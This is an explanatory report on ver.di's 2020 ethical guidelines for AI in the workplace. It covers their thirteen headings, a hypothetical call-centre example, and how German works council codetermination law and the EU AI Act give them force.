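# ver.di's ethical guidelines for developing and deploying artificial intelligence

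## Who produced the guidelines, and why

In March 2020 the German services union ver.di published "Ethical guidelines for the development and use of ...". The guidelines set out what people who plan, build, buy or use AI systems at work should consider so that the systems serve the common good and give employees good working conditions. They have no legal force, so companies and developers can follow them, negotiate over them or ignore them.

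ver.di meant the text to serve as a basis for discussion with developers, programmers and decision-makers, according to Hoppe and Müller (2020), in *Using AI in the office for good work*. It also addresses employees who help to conceive, plan, develop, purchase or use AI systems in their own companies and who therefore bear some responsibility for them. An in-house programmer or a purchasing officer is someone a union might represent, and also someone whose choices shape the working day of colleagues.

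### ver.di, works councils and good work

Five unions merged in 2001 to form ver.di, short for Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft, or united services union. It has nearly two million members in private and public services, including nurses, town hall staff, bank clerks, shop workers, call-centre agents and journalists. The union belongs to the DGB, the German Trade Union Confederation.

This membership explains part of the interest in AI. German debate about digitisation had concentrated on factories, under the label "Industry 4.0", and Hoppe and Müller objected that it paid little attention to office work, where people handle individual cases by entering data, settling travel expenses or applying legal rules to a claim. They had in mind chatbots in the customer service of banks and local transport companies, software that helps to select job applicants, and automated document processing.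 At the time, no more than a quarter of companies used AI in their offices or planned to. ver.di was therefore writing largely about systems that its members had not yet encountered, which made it natural to discuss design and purchasing as well as repairing the damage afterwards. Two years later, 21% of service-sector employees in a DGB survey said they worked with AI. Müller (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung*, gives figures of 41% for information and communication and 37% for finance and insurance.

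Inside a company, a union has less formal say over new technology than the works council (Betriebsrat), which the staff of a private employer elect to represent them. The Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz) lets staff elect one in any establishment with at least five permanent employees. Many council members also belong to a union, but the council represents the whole workforce. Public employees elect a staff council (Personalrat) instead, under separate laws.

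Codetermination (Mitbestimmung) is the general word for the legal rights of these bodies. HPR's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a set of conference slides from the main staff council of the Berlin administration, sorts the rights that bear on AI into three levels. Information rights require the employer to tell the council what it plans. Participation rights also require the employer to hear the council's view. Codetermination in the narrow sense requires the council's consent, and an arbitration panel decides if the two sides cannot agree. An ethics code adds nothing to these rights, but it might reach a developer or a buyer before any council has heard of the project.

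German unions use the term "good work" (Gute Arbeit) for work that is secure, healthy and fairly paid, and that leaves people room to make decisions and to develop. In 2007 they set up the DGB Good Work Index, a regular representative survey in which employees rate their own working conditions, and ver.di started its own Good Work initiative (Müller 2014, *Die ver.di-Initiative Gute Arbeit*). The initiative produced studies of single industries, including financial services, hospitals and IT. So when ver.di turned to AI, it already had a standard for judging the technology and more than ten years of practice in applying that standard.

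### From the first position to the guidelines

The pairing of "common good" with "good work" is older than ver.di's AI policy. In September 2018 Annette Mühlberg, who led the union's project group on digitalisation, gave a talk in Kiel titled *Gemeinwohl, Demokratie und Gute Arbeit in der digitalen Gesellschaft* ("Common Good, Democracy and Good Work in the Digital Society"). In it, Mühlberg (2018) updated a ten-point manifesto from 2008 on public services in the information society. Most of the update concerned cities, public data and open standards, but a few points already dealt with AI at work. Mühlberg argued, for instance, that call centres should not use AI to measure their agents' emotions and then assign work on that basis. She also argued that employees' representatives can only codetermine what they can understand, so software that organises work must not be a black box. Its makers,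 she added, should build the aims of good work and the common good into it.

ver.di took its first position on AI as such two months later, in November 2018, and added to it in May 2019. Its title asked what algorithms should learn, how they should learn it and, before either of those, what for. The order of the questions matters. For Hoppe and Müller the central issue was the goals behind the development and use of AI, which someone has to define as precisely as possible before anything else can follow. The main demands, as Müller later listed them, were these:

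- a public dialogue to work out a vision for AI in Germany, with democratic procedures to steer development afterwards;
- clear ethical rules, and criteria of good work, as conditions for using AI;
- "red lines", such as a ban on autonomous weapons;
- a responsible party for each system, a strictly limited purpose, an impact assessment on the model of EU data protection law, fixed ways for people to intervene, and product liability;
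- more research on AI safety and on work, and thorough testing of applications;
- compulsory labelling of chatbots and artificial voice agents;
- use of the profits from AI to strengthen social insurance, with shorter working hours as one answer to job losses;
- public funding for part-time study, and national rules on further training;
- participation of employees and their representatives at the earliest possible moment, with stronger codetermination and expert advice on AI for works councils;
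- compulsory assessment of health and safety risks before AI comes into use;
- protection of personal rights and human dignity.

Müller's slides give a single list for November 2018 and May 2019, so they do not show which demands were added with the extension.

Several of these demands are terse. In January 2024 ver.di's North Rhine-Westphalia branch explained the demands under nearly the same headings in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung erproben und Beschäftigte bei der rechtssicheren Nutzung* (2024), a statement submitted to the state parliament on the use of AI in public administration. Some of its wording may reflect what had happened since the demands were first made. On testing, the branch wrote of "conceptual deceleration", meaning that a thorough trial has to come before deployment, even if that slows things down. On profits, it asked that real wages rise at least as fast as productivity,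 or that working hours fall, or both. The impact assessment would require whoever is responsible for a system to estimate in advance how its data processing would affect the protection of personal data. The statement also connects risk assessment with the worry that AI will continue the trend towards more intensive work and narrow the decisions that employees can make for themselves. For that reason ver.di prefers systems that assist people to systems that act on their own.

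The first position is addressed mostly to legislators. Someone who buys claims-handling software for an insurance company can do nothing about autonomous weapons or the financing of social insurance, but can ask a supplier how the software reaches its results or involve the works council before signing a contract. The 2020 guidelines seem to fill this gap. Hoppe and Müller described them as continuing and deepening the earlier positions, particularly as guidance for those who develop, introduce and use AI. Müller gave several reasons for a union to have its own ethics code. It conveys a union's view, works as a checklist, and is a step towards a catalogue of requirements that people could apply when they plan, develop or buy a system. ver.di also wanted something to bring to discussions with professional bodies such as the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society.

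Other unions were moving in the same direction. In January 2019, the DGB had issued a discussion paper that asked for "good work by design", the idea that the shaping of working conditions should begin while an AI system is still being designed. In March 2020, the same month as ver.di's guidelines, the DGB published a concept paper, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Good Work*. The German version used an assessment list by the European Commission's expert group on AI as its model. The DGB noted that the group had written its list for AI in general, and it wanted questions suited to change inside a company. General ethics codes for AI already existed by 2020, but the unions felt they lacked one for the workplace.

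The union ver.di published its guidelines to mark the opening of the Observatory for Artificial Intelligence in Work and Society (AI Observatory) at the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. The observatory is part of the ministry's think tank on the digital working world, according to BMAS (2022), a study for the ministry. The timing makes sense because the new office was about to study how AI affects work, and ver.di presented its criteria on the day the office opened, or at least in the same month. The ministry was also an obvious place for unions to seek influence. The 2022 study lists staff of the DGB and IG Metall among its cooperation partners.

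### Who wrote the text

ver.di issued the guidelines in its own name. Neither the article by Hoppe and Müller nor Müller's later presentations name individual authors. Two people nevertheless stand close to the document, Lothar Schröder and Nadine Müller, and the evidence about them differs in kind.

Schröder was a member of ver.di's national executive board until September 2019, responsible for telecommunications and information technology. He was on the board when the union adopted its first AI position in November 2018 and when it extended that position the following May. He also represented the unions as an expert on the German parliament's Study Commission on AI (Enquete-Kommission), which brought together 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts and reported in October 2020. He had left the board by the time the guidelines appeared, but he still sat on the commission.

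A document from November 2020 shows how closely Schröder identified with the union's programme. In it, Schröder and Röspel (2020) picked out the passages of the commission's 800-page report that they thought most useful to unions. René Röspel was a Social Democratic member of parliament who chaired the commission's project group on work, education and research. The document opens with a table of 21 union demands, in which Schröder marked how far he thought the commission had accepted each one. Many of the demands match the position of 2018 and 2019, including the ban on autonomous weapons, the labelling of chatbots, the check for dangers before deployment, and the early involvement of employees and their representatives. The table is good evidence that Schröder promoted these demands, but it does not mention the guidelines by name and is no evidence that he drafted them.

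INPUT Consulting, a non-profit company in Stuttgart, published that selection. The preface describes a long collaboration with Schröder and a shared interest in digitalisation, AI and a socially acceptable design of work. The company also had ties to Müller, whose co-author in April 2020, Markus Hoppe, was on its research staff. Their article drew on SmartAIwork, a project on AI in office work that the federal research ministry funded. *Beschäftigteninteressen und Regulierungserfordernisse bei KI-Anwendungen* (Hoppe and Hermes 2021), a later volume from the same project, brought together INPUT Consulting and an author from IG Metall and gave a whole chapter to the role of unions. A fairly small circle of union officials and friendly researchers was working on AI and employment in these years. Ideas would have moved easily within it, which makes it harder to attribute any one of them to a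 single person.

Müller is more directly connected with the guidelines. She heads the department for Innovation and Good Work (Innovation und Gute Arbeit) at ver.di's national headquarters in Berlin, and within weeks of publication she explained in print what the guidelines were for and whom they addressed. She had worked on similar texts before. Her 2014 talk on the Good Work initiative was subtitled "guidelines for good digital work", and ver.di's *Gute Arbeit und Digitalisierung*, a collection on how to make digital work humane, names her as one of its two editors and Karl-Heinz Brandl as the person legally responsible for the publication. The department's website also carries the first AI position. Her department therefore probably prepared the guidelines or at least coordinated the drafting, but this is an inference from her post and her record.

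The inference is weaker for Schröder. He helped to lead the union while it developed the demands on which the guidelines build, and he may well have influenced their content, either before September 2019 or afterwards as an adviser. But he had been off the board for about six months when ver.di published them, and board members do not necessarily write what their staff produce. It is safest to describe the guidelines as a collective text of the union, which Müller's department has presented and explained since their publication. The organisers of the June 2026 conference of Berlin's main staff council gave her the "contra" side in a forum on whether AI is a curse or a blessing. Her slides, in the HPR collection, still included both the 2018 position and the 2020 guidelines.

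## What the guidelines ask for

The OECD includes ver.di's guidelines in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Its entry, *Ethical Guidelines for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the rest of the title as "The Common Good and Good Work by Design", which names the text's two aims. The common good is a standard for judging an AI system's purpose. Good work by design mostly means that developers and managers should think about the people who will work with a system while they can still change it.

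### The two aims

Müller partly explained the vaguer phrase, "common good" (Gemeinwohl), in *Sustainable use of AI*, an interview with the federal AI platform Plattform Lernende Systeme. She wants AI to be used mainly for the common good, with employees and their representatives helping to set the goals. In public transport, one of her examples, ver.di would welcome AI that helps control traffic, but not if it consumes so many resources that it cancels the climate benefit. The union also wants more staff with decent working conditions, whatever the software can do.

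The interests of passengers, drivers and the climate all count in this example and happen to align, but in other cases interests often won't. An insurer's new software might lower premiums and eliminate clerks' jobs, and a purchasing officer can't tell from the phrase "common good" how to weigh the lower premiums against the lost jobs. Hoppe and Müller wanted a political debate about where AI assistance makes sense and is socially desirable, which is reasonable but of little help to someone who has to choose a supplier within days.

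Asking about purpose first still makes sense. Eurofound (2023), the EU's research agency for living and working conditions, notes that medical ethics can start from a worthy goal, human welfare. Companies may develop technology without such a goal, so someone has to examine its purpose during research and design.

Müller told Plattform Lernende Systeme that the unions modelled the other phrase, "good work by design", on "privacy by design", which under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation means building data protection into a technology from the outset. It is unclear which union used the phrase first. The first clearly dated use of the exact words is in a DGB discussion paper from January 2019, *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of Tomorrow*. Müller's slides add the phrase in brackets to ver.di's demand for early participation, but they merge the positions of 2018 and 2019, so it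 could come from either one or from Müller's later summary.

The DGB repeated the 2019 definition in its concept paper of March 2020. The definition also calls for an impact assessment and for many people to take part, beginning when the company defines the system's objectives. Staff should therefore be involved before the company chooses a system.

Some of the experts Eurofound consulted warned that privacy by design would become a slogan, or a way to look ethical, unless companies also complied with meaningful rules. The same could easily happen to good work by design. Developers also control only part of the outcome. Müller acknowledges that the consequences depend on how a company organises tasks, sets performance targets, staffs its departments and trains people. The same document software can give a clerk more time for each customer or give the manager a reason to cut the team. This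 is probably why ver.di addressed buyers and users as well as programmers.

### The thirteen headings

Müller's 2023 slides list the guidelines as thirteen headings without commentary. ver.di's other statements and the DGB's concept paper show how the unions understood most of these terms around 2020, though the wording in the guidelines may differ.

The list starts with *usefulness*, which the German text pairs with "Sinnstiftung", roughly "giving meaning". A developer or buyer should be able to say what a system is for and who benefits. Sometimes the right answer will be not to automate a task. Hoppe and Müller argued that technical feasibility should not determine whether software replaces an office task, because there can be good reasons not to do so. The DGB suggests checking whether a company has documented its aims clearly enough for someone to verify them later.

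*Accessibility* would require, for example, that a clerk who relies on a screen reader can use a new claims system. The DGB wants companies to prioritize usability for employees and cites an international standard on how people interact with software. The guidelines list *non-discrimination* in the same entry as inclusion and gender justice. Developers would have to look for unfair patterns in data and results, and buyers would have to ask what the developers found, especially in software that ranks job applicants.

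Statistical corrections can remove some bias, but most of the experts in Eurofound's study thought developers alone could not deal with it, because training data reflect inequalities in society. One way to involve more people is KIDD, a federal labour ministry project in which up to 15 people with different perspectives examine a planned system and help turn their concerns into technical requirements. According to Müller's slides, such panels find about 80% of an AI system's problems, but the slides include no method for counting the problems the panels missed.

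Müller uses *sustainability* to refer to both the environment and the work itself. For the environment, a buyer might ask how much electricity a system uses. She calls work sustainable only if people can stay healthy and develop in it.

The guidelines cover *safety, robustness and labelling* under one heading. A robust system copes with errors and unusual inputs, which is difficult in office work. Hoppe and Müller pointed out that AI performs well within a narrow area but cannot respond adequately when the work changes unexpectedly. The DGB therefore asks for test phases in which employees report their experience and the company can still make changes. Labelling means telling people that they are dealing with AI, as the 2018 position already demanded for chatbots.

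The list also covers *job security and training*, which software developers rarely treat as their business. The DGB wants companies to work out in advance which jobs a system will affect, whether the workforce will shrink, who will need retraining and what will happen to pay grades. It also asks whether employees will get extra time to learn the system. This is a sensible question, because a training course is much less useful if employees still have to handle their usual caseload.

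Müller's slides include a favourable example from the insurer Ergo, where a bot reads medical assessments for care insurance and passes unresolved points to staff. One clerk said the bot reduced the workload and made the job more interesting. The department had not shrunk, and management had said it would cut no jobs. This is one employee's account in a union publication, so it shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how common it is.

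*Room to act and decide* concerns how much judgement employees keep. A programmer can present a result as a suggestion or make it hard to override, and a manager can punish people who disagree with it. The DGB asks how far an AI proposal binds the employee who receives it. It wants a human to make every final decision on hiring, instructions from a superior, warnings and dismissals.

*Health* is connected to this, sometimes in conflicting ways. Software that takes over simple cases removes monotonous work, but it can leave people with only difficult cases, and Hoppe and Müller warned that the added complexity could increase the workload. Müller has also said that digitisation in recent years increased mental stress and, as a result, mental illness and early retirement, citing several studies, including surveys with the DGB Good Work Index. Such self-ratings can show that strain and digital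 work occur together, but they are weaker evidence that one caused the other. They are still reason enough to check the amount and pace of work before a system is introduced, as ver.di wants.

*Personality rights* is a German legal term for a person's rights over matters such as their image, words and private life. Most obviously, these rights require developers to collect no more data about employees than the purpose requires. The DGB also wants to know who can see the data, how long the company keeps them and whether it plans to predict employees' behaviour. *Controllability* means that people can intervene, correct a system or stop using it. For unions, it also includes collective control through codetermination. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Arbeitswelt*, DGB Baden-Württemberg praises an agreement that obliges a public administration to assess AI before using it, including whether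 it can still be steered through codetermination.

The guidelines have separate headings for *explainability* and *transparency*, although people often use the words interchangeably. In the statements that Eurofound's experts agreed on, transparency means openness about what a system is for and what it can do, while explainability means that people can trace how it reached a decision. For example, a call-centre agent might know that software scores every call but not why a particular call scored low.

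An explanation also has to suit its audience. Source code may be enough for a developer but useless to a works council, so the DGB wants suppliers to provide something like an instruction leaflet that explains the system's criteria in ordinary language. Many experts doubt that anyone can fully explain machine-learning systems, while D'Cruz and colleagues, whom Eurofound quotes, suspect that designing systems to be inscrutable has more to do with corporate power than with technical need. Either way, if a supplier cannot explain a system well enough for its intended use, the buyer can choose another one.

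The last heading combines *data quality, responsibility and liability*. Poor data were already a practical obstacle to office AI in 2020, especially for small and medium-sized firms, according to Hoppe and Müller. Liability is harder to settle, because Eurofound's experts agreed that nobody should hold a machine accountable, but this leaves open whether the employer, the producer or the employee who used the system should answer for a mistake. The heading on room to act and decide seems relevant to this question, since a company that expects its staff to follow the software can hardly blame them when the software is wrong.

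### Using the headings as a checklist

Müller intended planners, developers and buyers to use the code as a checklist, and each group will apply the same heading differently. Under health, for example, a planner can ask whether a system will speed up the work, a developer can let users pause its alerts, and a buyer can ask the supplier for results from workplaces that already use it. Most of these questions become more expensive to answer once a contract is signed.

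A company first has to recognize that it is buying AI, which can be difficult because suppliers often add AI functions to ordinary software. Müller said in 2023 that there was no uniform definition of AI. Her 2026 slides for the HPR conference start from the definition in the EU's AI Act, which gives both sides of a negotiation something to refer to.

The DGB was more cautious about the format. Its concept paper covers six steps: objectives, requirements for suppliers, use of data, consequences for work, autonomy and responsibility, and finally tests and controls. The DGB says explicitly that its questions are meant to guide negotiations inside a company, not to serve as a checklist. A checklist is easier to misuse because a manager can tick off thirteen headings alone, whereas agreeing on objectives requires another person who can object. ver.di also wanted employees to take part, so the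 two organizations probably did not disagree about much.

It is also unclear whether developers would use such guidelines. Eurofound cites a review by Morley and colleagues, who found that most ethics tools for machine learning were hard to use and that this discouraged developers from trying them. The thirteen short headings on Müller's slides are easy to read but harder to apply, because they set no thresholds. For example, the list includes data quality but not the error rate at which a buyer should reject a system.

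### An illustration: voice analysis in a call centre

In a hypothetical example, a bank is considering new software for its telephone hotline in the spring of 2020. The software analyses the voices of callers and agents during each call, estimates their mood from pitch, speed and volume, and displays prompts such as "speak more slowly". Supervisors see a daily score for every agent.

Usefulness comes first. If the bank wants fewer angry callers, it should find out why they are angry. The cause may be a confusing letter or a twenty-minute wait, and voice analysis would fix neither. The bank might have a better case for voice analysis if new agents asked for live help with difficult calls, but then it would not need the supervisors' scores.

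The prompts could reduce an agent's room to act and decide. An experienced agent may have a good reason to speak quickly to a caller who has just lost a bank card. A prompt to slow down does little harm if the agent can ignore it without consequences, but it is in effect an instruction if ignoring it lowers the agent's daily score. Agents' health could also suffer, since they would have to manage their tone under constant measurement for eight hours, although a warning about abusive callers might spare them some strain.

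The guidelines also ask for explainability. An agent who receives a low score needs to know which calls and which features of their voice produced it. Nobody could check or contest an explanation like "The system detected insufficient empathy."

The hardest problem is the conflict between non-discrimination and personality rights. The software might misjudge people with a regional accent, older people or people who speak German as a second language. To find out, the bank would have to compare scores across these groups, using recordings of its agents linked to their age, sex and origin. Personality rights are a reason not to collect those data, because doing so would intrude further on the agents' privacy.

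Müller's list does not rank its headings. Eurofound observes that most ethics guidelines also leave their principles unranked and offer no guidance for conflicts between them. It cites a proposal by Vallor and colleagues to decide which principle matters most in the particular case, or to look for the solution that does the least ethical damage. The bank could, for example, pay volunteers from outside the company to record test calls. This would protect its agents' privacy, but volunteers reading a script may not sound much like tired agents at the end of a shift.

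ver.di's wider policy offers a much shorter answer. Hoppe and Müller called for a ban on collecting and processing employees' biometric data, meaning data about bodily features such as the voice, and they gave pilot projects in call centres as the reason. Under such a ban the bank could not analyse its agents' voices at all, so there would be nothing to test for fairness. That answer comes from a political demand, however, and a buyer who had only the thirteen headings would still have to make the choice. By 2023 the European Parliament had proposed adding emotion-recognition systems to the prohibitions in the planned AI Act, as Müller told her audience that year.

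### What the union added to earlier principles

Much of ver.di's list was standard by 2020. It covers privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a German foundation, counted well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, and nearly all of them mentioned these five topics.

The closest comparison to ver.di's guidelines is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019. The group set out seven key requirements and turned them into a self-assessment list in July 2020, as the science news service idw reported. Most of ver.di's headings have a counterpart among these requirements.

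| ver.di's heading | Closest requirement of the EU expert group |
|---|---|
| Controllability | Human agency and oversight |
| Safety, robustness and labelling | Technical robustness and safety; transparency, for labelling |
| Personality rights; data quality | Privacy and data governance |
| Explainability; transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; accessibility | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
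| Usefulness; sustainability | Societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Responsibility and liability | Accountability |
| Room to act and decide | Human agency and oversight, in part |
| Health | No requirement of its own |
| Job security and training | No requirement of its own |

The bottom three rows contain most of what the union added. The expert group had already considered work. The DGB acknowledged that the group identified the unequal power between employers and workers as needing particular attention, and a general duty to prevent harm would cover harm to employees. But a system could meet all seven requirements and still make work worse. For example, an insurer's document software might be accurate, secure, fair to customers and easy to explain, yet halve the department and leave the remaining clerks with the most exhausting cases all day. ver.di's headings give someone a reason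 to raise this before the insurer buys the software.

ver.di's thirteen headings apply to every system alike, so they don't help in deciding which purchases need a thorough examination. In October 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, instead sorted algorithmic systems into levels by how severe and how likely the possible damage was. More dangerous systems would face stricter obligations, from transparency duties to official approval, and the worst would be banned. The DGB adopted the idea of levels for its own procedure but objected that the commission had not considered the special conditions of the workplace.

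The commission also distinguished three degrees of influence on human decisions, which Müller included in her 2023 slides. In an algorithm-based decision, a person uses the computer's result as information. In an algorithm-driven decision, the result narrows the person's real choice. In an algorithm-determined decision, the system acts without a human decision. These distinctions make the union's heading on room to act and decide more precise. In the invented call centre, a prompt that agents are free to ignore leads to an algorithm-based decision. Once the bank counts ignored prompts against them, the decision becomes algorithm-driven, even though the software hasn't changed.

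## How the guidelines depend on codetermination

Nobody can take a company to court for ignoring ver.di's guidelines. Most ethics codes share this weakness. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) examined it in 21 major guidelines from governments, companies and researchers. Hagendorff asked whether such texts influence the decisions of people who develop AI and answered, "No, most often not." A company that breaks a code may lose some reputation or, at worst, its membership of a professional body, and Hagendorff thought neither was much of a threat. This theoretical review compared the guidelines with general practice in AI development but did not follow developers before and after they adopted a code.

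Hagendorff also suspected that companies like ethics codes because they make binding laws seem unnecessary. This hardly applies to ver.di, which was asking for laws at the same time. Hagendorff's more relevant observation is that the most popular topics in the reviewed codes, such as privacy and fairness, were those for which engineers have technical fixes. There is no such fix for an exhausting caseload, so someone has to negotiate it.

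The union answers the objection by tying its criteria to codetermination. A works council can write a criterion into a works agreement, a contract with the employer that applies "directly and mandatorily" under section 77 of the Works Constitution Act. Employees cannot give up their rights under the agreement unless the council consents. A labour court can then enforce a criterion such as explainability, which is only advice in the guidelines. But the employer has to sign the agreement, and it is only required to negotiate on some subjects.

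### What a works council can do

Suppose an insurer wants software that reads incoming claims and drafts decisions for its clerks. Under section 90 of the Act (Federal Ministry of Justice English text), the insurer must inform its works council "in due time" about planned working procedures, including the use of AI, and submit the necessary documents. It must also discuss the effects on the clerks' work early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview for employers, this duty applies before the employer makes its final decisions. This is close to good work by design, but the insurer only has to hear the council's objections and can still buy the software.

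The council may need help to understand what it has received. Section 80 allows it to call in an expert at the employer's expense, and the Act treats the expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI. The insurer therefore cannot refuse by claiming that the council can manage alone, but Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* points out that the two sides still have to reach an agreement about the expert.

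The council's strongest right concerns monitoring. Section 87(1) no. 6 requires its consent to technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court also includes devices that are only suitable for monitoring. Claims-processing software that logs which clerk approved which file, and when, would very probably need the council's consent, even if no manager planned to look at the logs.

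If the two sides cannot agree, either can turn to a conciliation committee (Einigungsstelle), which has an equal number of members from each side and an independent chair. If the sides cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The members vote first without the chair, who joins a further vote only after a tie. The committee's decision replaces an agreement between the two sides, and the employer pays the costs. The council can therefore withhold consent but has no absolute veto, since the committee can approve the software on conditions, such as denying supervisors access to individual logs.

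If an insurer skips this procedure, its council can ask a labour court to stop the rollout or suspend a system already in use, according to Covington's advice to employers. The court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

Other sections of the Act deal with health, training and the selection of staff. The rights in the Act vary a good deal in strength from one of ver.di's headings to another.

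| ver.di's heading | Main provision | Can the council force a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness; room to act and decide | Section 90 | No, it can only insist on information and consultation |
| Explainability; transparency | Section 80 | It can enforce access to documents, but not a more explainable system |
| Personality rights | Section 87(1) no. 6 | Yes, if the system is suitable for monitoring |
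| Health | Sections 87(1) no. 7 and 91 | Yes, on protective measures under safety law and on relief from obvious special burdens |
| Non-discrimination | Section 95 | Yes, on guidelines for hiring, transfers, regrading and dismissals |
| Training | Section 97 | Yes, if the change leaves employees without sufficient skills |
| Job security | Sections 92a, 111 and 112 | It cannot prevent job cuts, but can force a social plan after a major change |

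The first row is a problem for ver.di because the union puts a system's purpose first, but the council has only a right to be heard on it. The Bundestag's research service (2021) noted that, for digital technology in general, the Act expressly requires codetermination for monitoring but has no express rule for other uses, so a council has to find a suitable right case by case.

In practice, a works council can probably achieve more than the table suggests. An insurer that needs the council's consent to the logs has a reason to negotiate over caseloads and retraining at the same time. But this bargaining power comes from the council's rights over monitoring, so the council loses it if the employer can show that the software cannot monitor anyone.

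All of this depends on the company having a works council. Without one, section 81 still requires the employer to tell employees how planned technology will affect their jobs and to consult them about health and safety, but no one can withhold consent on their behalf.

### The 2021 reform and why ver.di wanted more

When ver.di published its guidelines, the Act did not yet mention AI. In October 2020, the Study Commission on AI called for a renewal of employees' rights, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights* by the law firm FGvW. The Works Council Modernisation Act followed on 18 June 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use*.

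The law firm Freshfields observed that the reform put the term "artificial intelligence" into three provisions without defining it. The addition to section 90 clarifies that plans for working procedures include plans to use AI. The addition to section 95 clarifies that a council's right to approve selection guidelines also applies when the employer uses AI to draft them. The rule on experts changed more, because employers lost an argument they could previously use to refuse an expert.

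Müller was unimpressed by the reform. ver.di had already wanted easier access to experts during the labour ministry's debate about "Work 4.0", and in her view lawmakers had now granted it only for AI. Above all, she wanted a binding "procedural" right of codetermination covering the whole process, which the reform lacked. Existing rights cover single subjects such as monitoring or training. A procedural right would let a works council insist on an agreed sequence of steps for every AI project, from the first idea to checks during operation.

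The main argument for this is that AI systems change after they are introduced. The insurer's council might approve software that drafts simple letters, and six months later an update might rank claims by suspected fraud and send all the difficult ones to the same few clerks. Existing law still applies after such a change, because section 87 covers the "introduction and use" of monitoring technology and health protection continues during operation, but the council has to notice the change before it can object.

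Codetermination on AI can be hard in practice. *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (Köhne, von Richthofen and Send 2023) reports on an online workshop with 26 works council members and union officials in January 2022. Participants said that employers and manufacturers shared too little information, so councils often did not know whether and where a company used AI. Some used data protection or safety law to obtain details. Systems also worked differently across departments and changed significantly over time, even after a pilot phase. The participants therefore preferred works agreements that regulate the process over ones that fix technical details. Most of them belonged to an IG Metall network on AI and automation, so they were probably better prepared than the average council member.

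Müller's slides list several forms such an agreement could take, drawn from a white paper by Plattform Lernende Systeme. A company could set up an AI council with equal numbers of employer and employee representatives, or make "living agreements" that the parties regularly adapt as a system learns.

### From criteria to procedure

A practical handbook on AI from the publisher Bund-Verlag contains a detailed version of this idea. Lothar Schröder, the former ver.di board member, co-wrote its chapter on generative AI with Matthias Spielkamp and Karl-Heinz Brandl, and the current edition also covers the EU's AI Act. The handbook has a section on ver.di's approach to ethics and calls its own model "KI-Lagom", after a Swedish word that roughly means "just the right amount". The model has eleven phases:

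1. requirements for purchasing and development;
2. an "AI profile" that gives employees' representatives a first overview of the system;
3. a review by the company's data protection officer;
4. an impact assessment;
5. a risk assessment and classification;
6. training and testing of the system;
7. an assessment of hazards to health and safety;
8. documentation;
9. formal involvement of the works council or staff council;
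10. the start of regular operation, with information for those affected;
11. monitoring, through continuing checks and evaluation.

The sequence sets out when someone has to address each of ver.di's headings. For example, an insurer applying the heading on health could ask suppliers in phase 1 how their software had affected caseloads elsewhere. It could estimate the effect on its own clerks in phase 4, examine mental strain in phase 7 and compare the estimate with actual caseloads in phase 11. The handbook divides ergonomics into thirteen topics, including mental strain, working hours and performance requirements, and provides questions for checking a system.

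The works council's formal involvement comes ninth, which may seem odd, because by then the company has spent money on tests and documents and few managers will want to start again. The AI profile in phase 2 is supposed to prevent this by bringing representatives in early, and section 90 requires the company to inform the council early in any case. A company that treated phase 9 as the council's first chance to comment would defeat the list's purpose even while following it.

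Phase 11 addresses systems that change after approval. Like the guidelines, however, the model binds an employer only through a works agreement. The DGB therefore argues in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) that works councils should be able to enforce "framework process agreements", which would set the procedure for all AI projects in a company and vary the effort according to risk.

### What employees and their representatives report

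ver.di had looked for evidence on participation early. Müller used two surveys to support the demand for wider rights: the union's own Innovation Barometer of 2019, on AI in the service sector, and an online survey from 2021 in which INPUT Consulting asked works and staff councils about their role in shaping AI. From the first she took a wish for stronger codetermination and for more information and advice, and from the second the conclusion that an extension of codetermination was urgently needed. Council members who ask for more rights are expressing a view about their own powers, so this tells us more about how they saw their position than about how a new law would work. Both surveys also predate the spread of generative AI.

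The DGB's 2026 overview gives more recent figures, from a 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees by Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. In the survey, 62.1% said they used AI at work. Among those whose use had increased over the previous five years, the employer had officially introduced the most important application in only 48.6% of cases. Often, then, employees have brought the tool to work themselves, and the council has no employer's plan to examine. The rights in section 90 do little in these cases, and an eleven-phase procedure that begins with purchasing would do little either.

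ver.di's own survey of the information and communications industry in 2025 drew more than 13,000 participants. Only 5% said they had substantial influence on how AI was introduced at their workplace, while 52.6% reported that AI had increased the monitoring of their work. At the same time, 70.9% felt well qualified for the new demands. The combination suggests that lack of influence was a bigger problem for these employees than lack of skill, although an industry full of technicians is hardly typical of ver.di's membership.

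IG Metall received more mixed responses from works councils in 2,600 companies. They reported that AI made work easier in 73% of cases and increased external control and surveillance in 32%. The chemical and energy union IGBCE asked around 10,000 employees about works agreements on AI, and a third knew of one in their company. Others may have had one without knowing it, since IGBCE found that production workers heard about such agreements less often than IT and research staff.

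### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats employment as a high-risk area. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected employees before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Covington notes that an employer who fails to do so may be fined.

This is a modest gain for a German works council because the duty applies only to high-risk systems, whereas section 90 covers AI of any kind and includes consultation. Müller reported in 2023 that the European Parliament wanted to require consultation when employers introduce AI, but Article 26(7) requires only information. The AI Act leaves stronger national rights intact and lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers. The DGB regards this opening clause as the legal basis for extending codetermination.

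Works councils can also use the AI Act indirectly, because they have a general duty to see that employers observe laws that protect employees. Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's *Betriebsratsrechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025), a set of slides from a union-linked labour law institute, counts Article 26(7) and the AI literacy duty in Article 4 among these laws. A council could therefore cite Article 4 when asking for training records.

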